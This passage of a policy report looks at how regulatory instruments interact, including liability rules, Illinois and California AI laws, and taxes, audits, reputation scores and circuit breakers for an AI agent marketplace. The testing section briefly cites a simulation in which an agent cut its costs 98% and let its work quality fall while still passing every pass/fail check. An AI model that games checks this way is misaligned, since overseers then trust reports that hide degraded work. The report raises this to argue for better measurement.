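| Rule requiring thorough care | Thorough | Thorough | 11 | 21 |
| Liability and the basic rule | Basic | Thorough | 12.5 | 18.5 |

The last combination has the lowest total cost. A regulator relying on rules alone should require thorough care, but with liability in place it should require only basic care, because the threat of a lawsuit encourages further care. Shavell's main result about using the two together is that the best minimum standard is lower than it would be without liability. The two instruments overlap, so together they cut expected harm by $42.5 million, compared with $40 million for liability alone.

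In 1990, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave another reason for using both rules and liability. Under negligence law, a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. A company that can't predict what the court will demand may take too little care or, to be safe, too much. A rule that sets a minimum standard corrects the first mistake, so it complements liability when uncertainty makes companies careless, but it is redundant when uncertainty makes them overcautious. Courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable care means for AI agents, so uncertainty is probably high, but it is unclear whether it makes developers careless or overcautious.

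### When meeting the minimum is a defence

These benefits depend on courts being free to expect more than the rule's minimum. Suppose instead that a company that meets the basic rule can't lose a lawsuit. The riskier company in the example would then have no legal reason to pay for thorough care and would drop to basic care. Expected harm would rise to $27.5 million, compared with $15 million under liability alone, so combining the rule with liability would be counterproductive.

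The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would have come close to this. It would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. As introduced in February, the bill required a developer to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and to follow the protocol. The protection covered harm caused by ordinary carelessness, but not harm that a developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

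The bill listed topics for the protocol without setting a required level of safety, so each developer could largely choose its own level. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by letting a US agency evaluate its models, so cooperating with one regulator would have removed the threat of lawsuits.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). An Anthropic representative called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", but the bill makes an exception for recklessness. Such a defence also has benefits, because it gives companies a reason to adopt a protocol and reduces the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues worried about. If the basic rule in the example required thorough care, a defence would do no harm, because both companies would already be taking that care.

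By contrast, the duties in SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, add to those under other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. California and New York have similar clauses. A developer can still point to its compliance in court, but these laws don't make compliance a complete defence.

### A weak rule in the wrong place

The state laws impose duties on the companies that train models. A business that builds an agent on someone else's model, or a marketplace where agents trade, has no duties under them unless it is also a frontier developer. Reid and colleagues find that as agents start to deal with outsiders, fewer of the available controls are within reach of the organisation that deployed them, and some risks are nobody's responsibility. This seems to be a reason to add a rule for these businesses, though a weak one could make agents less safe.

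Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how in a theoretical model with a developer, which makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for customers. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the specialist's product, the developer's model or both.
2. The developer invests in performance and safety.
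3. The specialist adds more of either and sells the product.
4. The two companies share the revenue.

In the main example, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, and the companies split it equally. Adding an amount x of safety costs x². Each company therefore earns 0.5x − x² from its own contribution and does best by adding 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. (Performance works the same way.)

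Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already does. If the developer keeps investing as before, it earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 from safety. If it invests nothing, the specialist has to reach 0.4 alone, and the developer earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The developer therefore stops investing, and the product's safety falls to 0.4. The table applies the same reasoning to other rules.

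| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 for the developer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In this example, a rule that applies only to the specialist backfires when it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. The developer moves first and can count on the rule to make the specialist make up any shortfall. This can happen even when the specialist seems at first to meet the rule easily.

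The rules in the last row, which cover both companies, double the product's safety and raise each company's profit from about 0.38 to 0.44. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. Each would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to follow through unless rules require it of both.

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs have this general quadratic form and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. This is true even if the companies can negotiate how to split the revenue. In their model, a rule that applies only to the developer never backfires.

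The result depends on several strong assumptions. It assumes that customers pay for safety, because if they didn't, safety without regulation would be zero and couldn't fall. It also assumes that a single number can measure safety, and that a unit of safety counts the same whether the specialist or the developer adds it. The specialist is assumed to be unable to make the model less safe, although Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a model sometimes does. Both companies are assumed to know the rules and each other's costs, and not to cheat. Nobody has tested the prediction on real AI companies.

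The model gives some support to the states' choice to regulate developers, but their laws mostly require disclosure rather than a minimum level of safety. It applies more directly to a platform that audits agents before admitting them. If the pass mark is slightly below what agents already achieve, the developer of the underlying model might leave more of the safety work to the agents' owners, and the agents could end up less safe than before. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a mark above the current level prevents that fall in safety, although the developer still leaves all the work to the specialist. Adding a separate standard for the underlying model makes its developer do some of the work, but the two standards together can still reduce safety if both are weak.

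### Two supervisors for the same bank

Regulators can also apply the same rule differently. The best evidence is *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study of American banking by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks and rate each one from 1 (best) to 5. A fixed schedule determines whose turn it is, so the researchers could compare how the two treated the same bank.

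Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors then partly undid this by upgrading banks more often. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital relative to their risks and earned lower returns.

In states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid. This suggests that leniency was harmful, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison within banks because lenient states may have differed in other ways. The researchers attributed the leniency mainly to greater concern for the local economy and partly to fewer resources. They found no support for the explanation that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks.

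Federal supervisors caught problems that state supervisors would have let pass, but alternating with the states also delayed federal examinations. If examinations are 12 to 18 months apart, a bank waits two to three years between federal ones. The study therefore doesn't show whether two supervisors are better than one.

Under the AI laws, by contrast, California, New York and Illinois can all examine the same incident at once, so a lenient attorney general in one state can't cancel a fine in another. Developers are therefore likely to follow the strictest reading of the shared definition. This protects the public better than having regulators take turns, but a state that reads the definition too broadly could burden the whole country.

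### When one regulator is idle

The strongest reason for having several regulators is that any one of them may fail to act. Governor Gavin Newsom defended SB 53 partly by noting that there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation, the Daily Herald reported.

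Some theory supports this argument. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 1999 that dividing a regulator's powers among several regulators can make them harder for a company to capture. If each regulator knows only part of what the company wants to hide, the company gains less by winning over one of them.

Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of ignoring a serious incident, because of capture, lack of staff or politics. If three such regulators fail independently, the chance that all of them ignore it is 2.7%. But each may relax because it expects the others to act. Each regulator's chance of ignoring the incident would have to more than double, to about 67%, before three regulators were no better than one, since 0.67³ is about 0.3.

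The three states are not fully independent, though, because a court ruling against one state's law could threaten the others. Much of the wording is the same, and developers can make the same legal arguments in all three. The EU and the FTC are less likely to fail at the same time, since they rely on different laws and look for different kinds of harm.

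## How should a combination be chosen and tested?

A marketplace for AI agents can choose all of its oversight instruments together, whereas nobody can redesign American and European AI law as one package. The most developed advice on choosing instruments together comes from environmental policy, although much of it rests on argument and case studies.

### Which instruments belong together

Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Regulatory pluralism* (1999), sorted pairs of instruments into four groups. Their related article, *Designing Smart Regulation*, supplies the examples here.

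- Some pairs are complementary in any setting. A legal limit on pollution works well with a voluntary programme for going further, because companies that don't volunteer still have to meet the limit.
- Some pairs are incompatible. A carbon tax lets each company find its own cheapest way to cut emissions, and a rule that prescribes one technology takes that choice away.
- Some pairs work only in sequence. South Australia paid landowners when it refused them permission to clear land, then stopped paying once opposition to the clearing ban had largely faded.
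- For the remaining pairs, the result depends on the context.

Even the first two groups come with conditions. The voluntary programme is useless if it aims for the same pollution level as the legal limit. A local standard on top of a pollution tax can be justified if the pollution harms people nearby. "Incompatible" here refers largely to cost. A technology rule and the tax could still count as overlapping when judged by harm, because the rule may cut emissions further than the tax alone would.

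*Designing an effective climate-policy mix* (van den Bergh, Castro and colleagues, 2021) gives a more precise test for adding a rule to a tax. The rule adds its full effect if it requires cuts that cost more than the tax, and nothing if it requires cuts that the tax has already made worthwhile. Suppose a platform charges $10 per unit of harm, and owners can prevent data leaks for $6 a unit and fabricated reviews for $15. The charge already gives owners a reason to prevent leaks, so a compulsory leak test would be redundant, but a compulsory check for fabricated reviews would not, because preventing them costs more than the charge.

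This assumes that owners respond to the charge as a calculating business would, but the evidence on how people respond to combined incentives is mixed. Van den Bergh and colleagues cite ten studies, mostly field experiments, that combined financial incentives with information or nudges. The instruments strengthened each other in two studies, weakened each other in two, and did neither in six. Only a minority of such studies made all the comparisons needed for a firm conclusion.

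A study of about 42,000 American households measured the effects of two kinds of message about electricity use, separately and together. Together, the messages reduced demand by 6.8%, compared with 5.9% for the sum of their separate effects.

### Starting gently and escalating

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, developed the best-known way to use instruments in sequence. A regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence, but only as far as the company's conduct requires. If the company responds well, the regulator moves back down (Gunningham, 2015).

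*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how this worked at a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a wrongly closed valve caused a leak, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed the refinery as a high priority violator. A minor release the next year therefore brought double the usual fine. The refinery left the category in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

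Blundell and colleagues used records from 2007 to 2013 to model when American plants decide to make such investments. In the published version, they estimate that ending the escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Keeping pollution at its current level without escalation would require 519% more in fines. These estimates come from simulations based on real plants' behaviour, not from a trial.

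Being a high priority violator was as bad for the average plant as a $10,900 fine every quarter, possibly because it hurt the plant's reputation. The draft also found that steeper escalation would have only a small long-run effect on pollution.

The case for escalation may be weaker on an agent platform. In the model, escalation is valuable partly because regulators find fines costly to impose. A platform that keeps the fines may not mind imposing them, so it could simply charge every owner for the harm done.

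The gentle steps at the bottom also have less support. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied enforcement of American water pollution rules in one industry and detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. When the EPA tested messages to building contractors about lead paint rules, a threatening message improved compliance more than cooperative ones. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, note that researchers have rarely tested the theory as a whole.

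Persuasion may also depend on a credible threat. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American power companies set up an institute to police their own plants. After five years of frustration with plants that wouldn't improve, it turned to the government regulator, which could close them.

Gunningham and Sinclair advise against gradual escalation when there is a serious risk of irreversible or catastrophic damage, and would use several instruments at once instead. They also advise against it when the regulator has only one chance to influence someone. A platform is in much the same position when an owner can easily return under a new name, because it can't escalate against an owner it doesn't recognise.

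They also argue that a tax can't escalate because every polluter pays the same rate. Software makes it easy to set individual rates, but a rate that doubles for repeat offenders no longer matches the harm they do, which makes the tax a fine.

### The six pairs

How any two of the four instruments interact on an agent platform depends on context. In the table, "measured" means an experiment tested the pair, "modelled" means the result follows from a worked model, and "inferred" means the result follows only from how the instruments work.

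| Pair | Likely interaction | What would reverse it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and audit | Reinforcing, if the tax depends on owners' reports | The platform can measure the harm itself, so the audit is redundant | Modelled |
| Tax and reputation | Overlapping, since both make harm costly | Both rely on owners' reports, so owners have more reason to hide harm | Inferred |
| Tax and circuit breaker | Overlapping, if a modest charge slows agents before a halt | A flat tax drives out the agents that keep the market steady | Inferred |
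| Audit and reputation | Reinforcing, since audits correct scores and scores guide audits | A valuable cut-off score puts pressure on auditors to be lenient | Measured, but only for detecting rule-breakers |
| Audit and circuit breaker | Overlapping, since the breaker is fast and the audit is thorough | Honest reports trigger a freeze, so owners hide harm | Modelled |
| Reputation and circuit breaker | Overlapping, since one deals with lasting problems and the other with sudden ones | Both use the same risk score, so one is redundant | Inferred |

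Ye and Steinhardt's experiments support the fourth row. No one has measured the combined effect of any of the six pairs on total harm from AI agents, so the table is a list of hypotheses to check.

### Choosing instruments for one marketplace

Suppose 1,000 agents with different owners sell data and research on a marketplace. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement federated governance, because the owners accept shared rules and none controls the whole system. The marketplace operator estimates total harm at 100 units a month and matches each kind of harm with an instrument.

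| Harm | Units a month | Instrument | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding sellers with requests | 40 | Charge on requests above 200 an hour | Request counts at the network gateway |
| Fabricated research | 35 | Reputation score | Buyers' reports, which the platform checks |
| Leaked customer files | 20 | Audit | Test files that the auditor plants |
| Chain reactions of failures | 5 | Circuit breaker | Failed payments, from the payment company |

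There are four targets, so the Tinbergen rule allows four instruments. If flooding were the only problem, the operator could stop after the first row.

**Finding the binding rule.** The marketplace already limits each agent to 1,000 requests an hour. Fifty agents are at that limit, and the rest send fewer than 200. Each request earns the fifty 0.3 cents, so a charge of 0.1 cents would leave them at the limit. With a charge of 0.4 cents, they would lose money on every request above 200 and would stop there. The charge would then be the binding rule, and the old limit would matter only if the charge failed. But if both rely on the same counter, one fault could disable both.

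The four instruments use different data, and keeping it separate should prevent a missing entry in one log from defeating them all. But taxes, audits and reputation systems all depend on identifying each agent's owner. The circuit breaker can stop an agent without that information, which makes it more valuable than its five units of harm suggest.

**Decide what triggers what.** The operator might adopt these rules:

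- Repeated complaints trigger an audit, not a penalty.
- A bad audit result lowers the agent's score. Repeated bad results lead to a smaller spending limit, then suspension and finally exclusion.
- A halt triggers an audit of the agents involved, but their scores stay the same until the auditor has worked out which of them caused the problem.
- An owner who reports a past leak pays for the harm but avoids a freeze, so that owners have less reason to hide leaks.
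- An agent that is still leaking files stops at once, since nobody can undo a leak.

Triggers also need what Gunningham and Sinclair call a buffer zone, a gap between the trigger and the unacceptable level of harm. If a chain reaction costs an operator $2,000 a minute and stopping all the delegated tasks takes ten minutes, the operator will lose another $20,000 after the halt begins. To keep total losses below $100,000, the operator has to halt trading before losses reach $80,000.

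Before launch, the operator should set a review date and decide what result would lead it to drop or tighten each instrument. Gunningham and Sinclair compare three countries that relied on voluntary agreements with industry in the 1990s. The United States only implied that legal targets would follow if its climate agreements failed, while New Zealand explicitly threatened a carbon tax. Australia had already legislated a quota on certain ozone-depleting chemicals that would take effect automatically if companies missed their targets.

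The automatic version leaves less room for lobbying, which could matter to a marketplace whose largest customers are also its worst offenders. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) write in *Smart regulation* that governments often hesitated to escalate for fear of offending business, and tended to choose a "grab bag" of instruments over a carefully matched set.

### Testing all sixteen combinations

A simulation can show how the four instruments interact if it tests all 16 combinations of them, from none to all four. Existing simulations mostly change one instrument at a time or test a whole package.

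Eleven of the sixteen combinations are enough to study every instrument alone and every pair. The other five show whether results for pairs predict what happens when three or four instruments are used together. Van den Bergh and colleagues assume that interactions among three or more instruments are small, but only because there is little research on them.

A standard shortcut is to run only eight of the combinations, but the results then can't separate the interaction between the tax and the audit from the one between the reputation system and the circuit breaker.

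The agents in a test need to be able to adapt, so they should know the rules, remember their penalties and have enough rounds to change their behaviour. A test with scripted agents like SWARM's wouldn't show whether owners hide harm to avoid a freeze.

The test also needs to give agents a way to leave the marketplace being overseen. The researchers could add a second marketplace with no oversight instruments and count the harm there too, so that they don't treat harm that moved there as harm prevented.

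Researchers should measure harm on a continuous scale, with data that none of the instruments use. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's companion simulations, an agent cut its costs by 98% while the quality of its work declined. The agent still passed every pass/fail check, but the decline showed up in continuous measures.

Each instrument also needs a sensible setting before the main test begins. If a circuit breaker's threshold is so strict that it freezes honest agents, the results will reflect that threshold more than the effects of circuit breakers in general.

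### Reading the result

In the earlier example, harm was 100 units with no instrument, 60 with A alone and 70 with B alone. Suppose 50 units remain when A and B are tested together.

1. A is the better instrument on its own and leaves 60 units. The pair leaves 50, so B is not redundant.
2. The separate cuts are 40 and 30. A reinforcing pair would therefore cut more than 70 units, but this pair cuts only 50, so it is overlapping.
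3. Two independent layers would leave 42 units. The pair leaves 8 more than that, so it is weaker.

When added to A, B prevents 10 units of harm instead of the 18 expected if the two worked independently. If B also blocks 15 units of useful trade, it would be worth adding at the expected 18 but isn't at the measured 10.

The next step is to find out why the pair fell short. A and B may miss many of the same harmful acts. If all the acts are equally harmful and agents behave the same way throughout, a correlation of 0.36 between the misses would explain the result. In that case, giving the instruments different data might help.

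Alternatively, the agents may have changed their behaviour when they faced both instruments. The researchers could check by repeating the four conditions with agents that can't adapt. If those agents leave 42 units of harm, the extra 8 probably come from adaptation. The operator should then look at the incentives, because new data sources might not help.

The 8-unit difference could also be due to chance. Suppose harm varies between runs of the same combination with a standard deviation of 10 units. With five runs of each combination, the gap between 50 and 42 has a standard error of about 6.3 units, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. With 25 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 2.8 units, and the same gap would be much stronger evidence. Testing all sixteen combinations at 25 runs each would take 400 runs.

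### Staged rollout on a real platform

Simulated agents may not behave like real ones, so a platform should also introduce its instruments in stages and learn from the results. Tax authorities already run such experiments on real companies. Lange (2025), in *Hard versus Soft Intervention*, compared 1,974 randomised audits with 8,000 information letters. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024), in *How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance?*, told randomly chosen groups of companies that their chance of an audit was 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%, and also tested moral appeals.

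The order of the stages determines what an operator can learn. If it introduces A across the platform and then adds B, harm might fall from 100 to 60 and then to 50. The operator can then decide whether B is worth keeping, but it can't tell whether A makes B less effective because it never observes B alone. If half the platform starts with A and the other half with B, and each half later adds the other, the operator can observe all four conditions (neither, A alone, B alone and both).

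Agents that trade or move between the two halves can distort the comparison. Suppose a tax in one half shifts 10 units of harm to the other half and prevents none. Harm falls from 100 to 90 in the taxed half and rises from 100 to 110 in the other. The tax seems to have cut harm by 20 units, although total harm hasn't changed. The operator can reduce this problem by dividing the platform into markets with little trade or movement between them, but the results will be less certain if there are few such markets.

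Owners may replace their agents' models during the trial, so every stage needs a comparison group that hasn't yet received the new instrument. Owners may also change their behaviour before an announced start date. Switching an instrument off may not restore the old conditions, just as removing the day-care fine didn't.

Some harms are too serious for a staged trial. An operator shouldn't leave half its customers exposed to leaks of medical records to get a clean comparison. It could instead protect everyone from the start and vary something less dangerous, such as the size of a charge or the share of audits it assigns at random.

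Rare events are the hardest to study this way. If a chain reaction happens once every two years on average, a 90-day trial has only about a 12% chance of including one. From a trial without one, the operator could learn how much trade is lost to the circuit breaker, but almost nothing about how well it works in a crisis. To test that, the operator would need simulations and drills, in which staff deliberately trigger a halt and check whether the delegated tasks stop as well.
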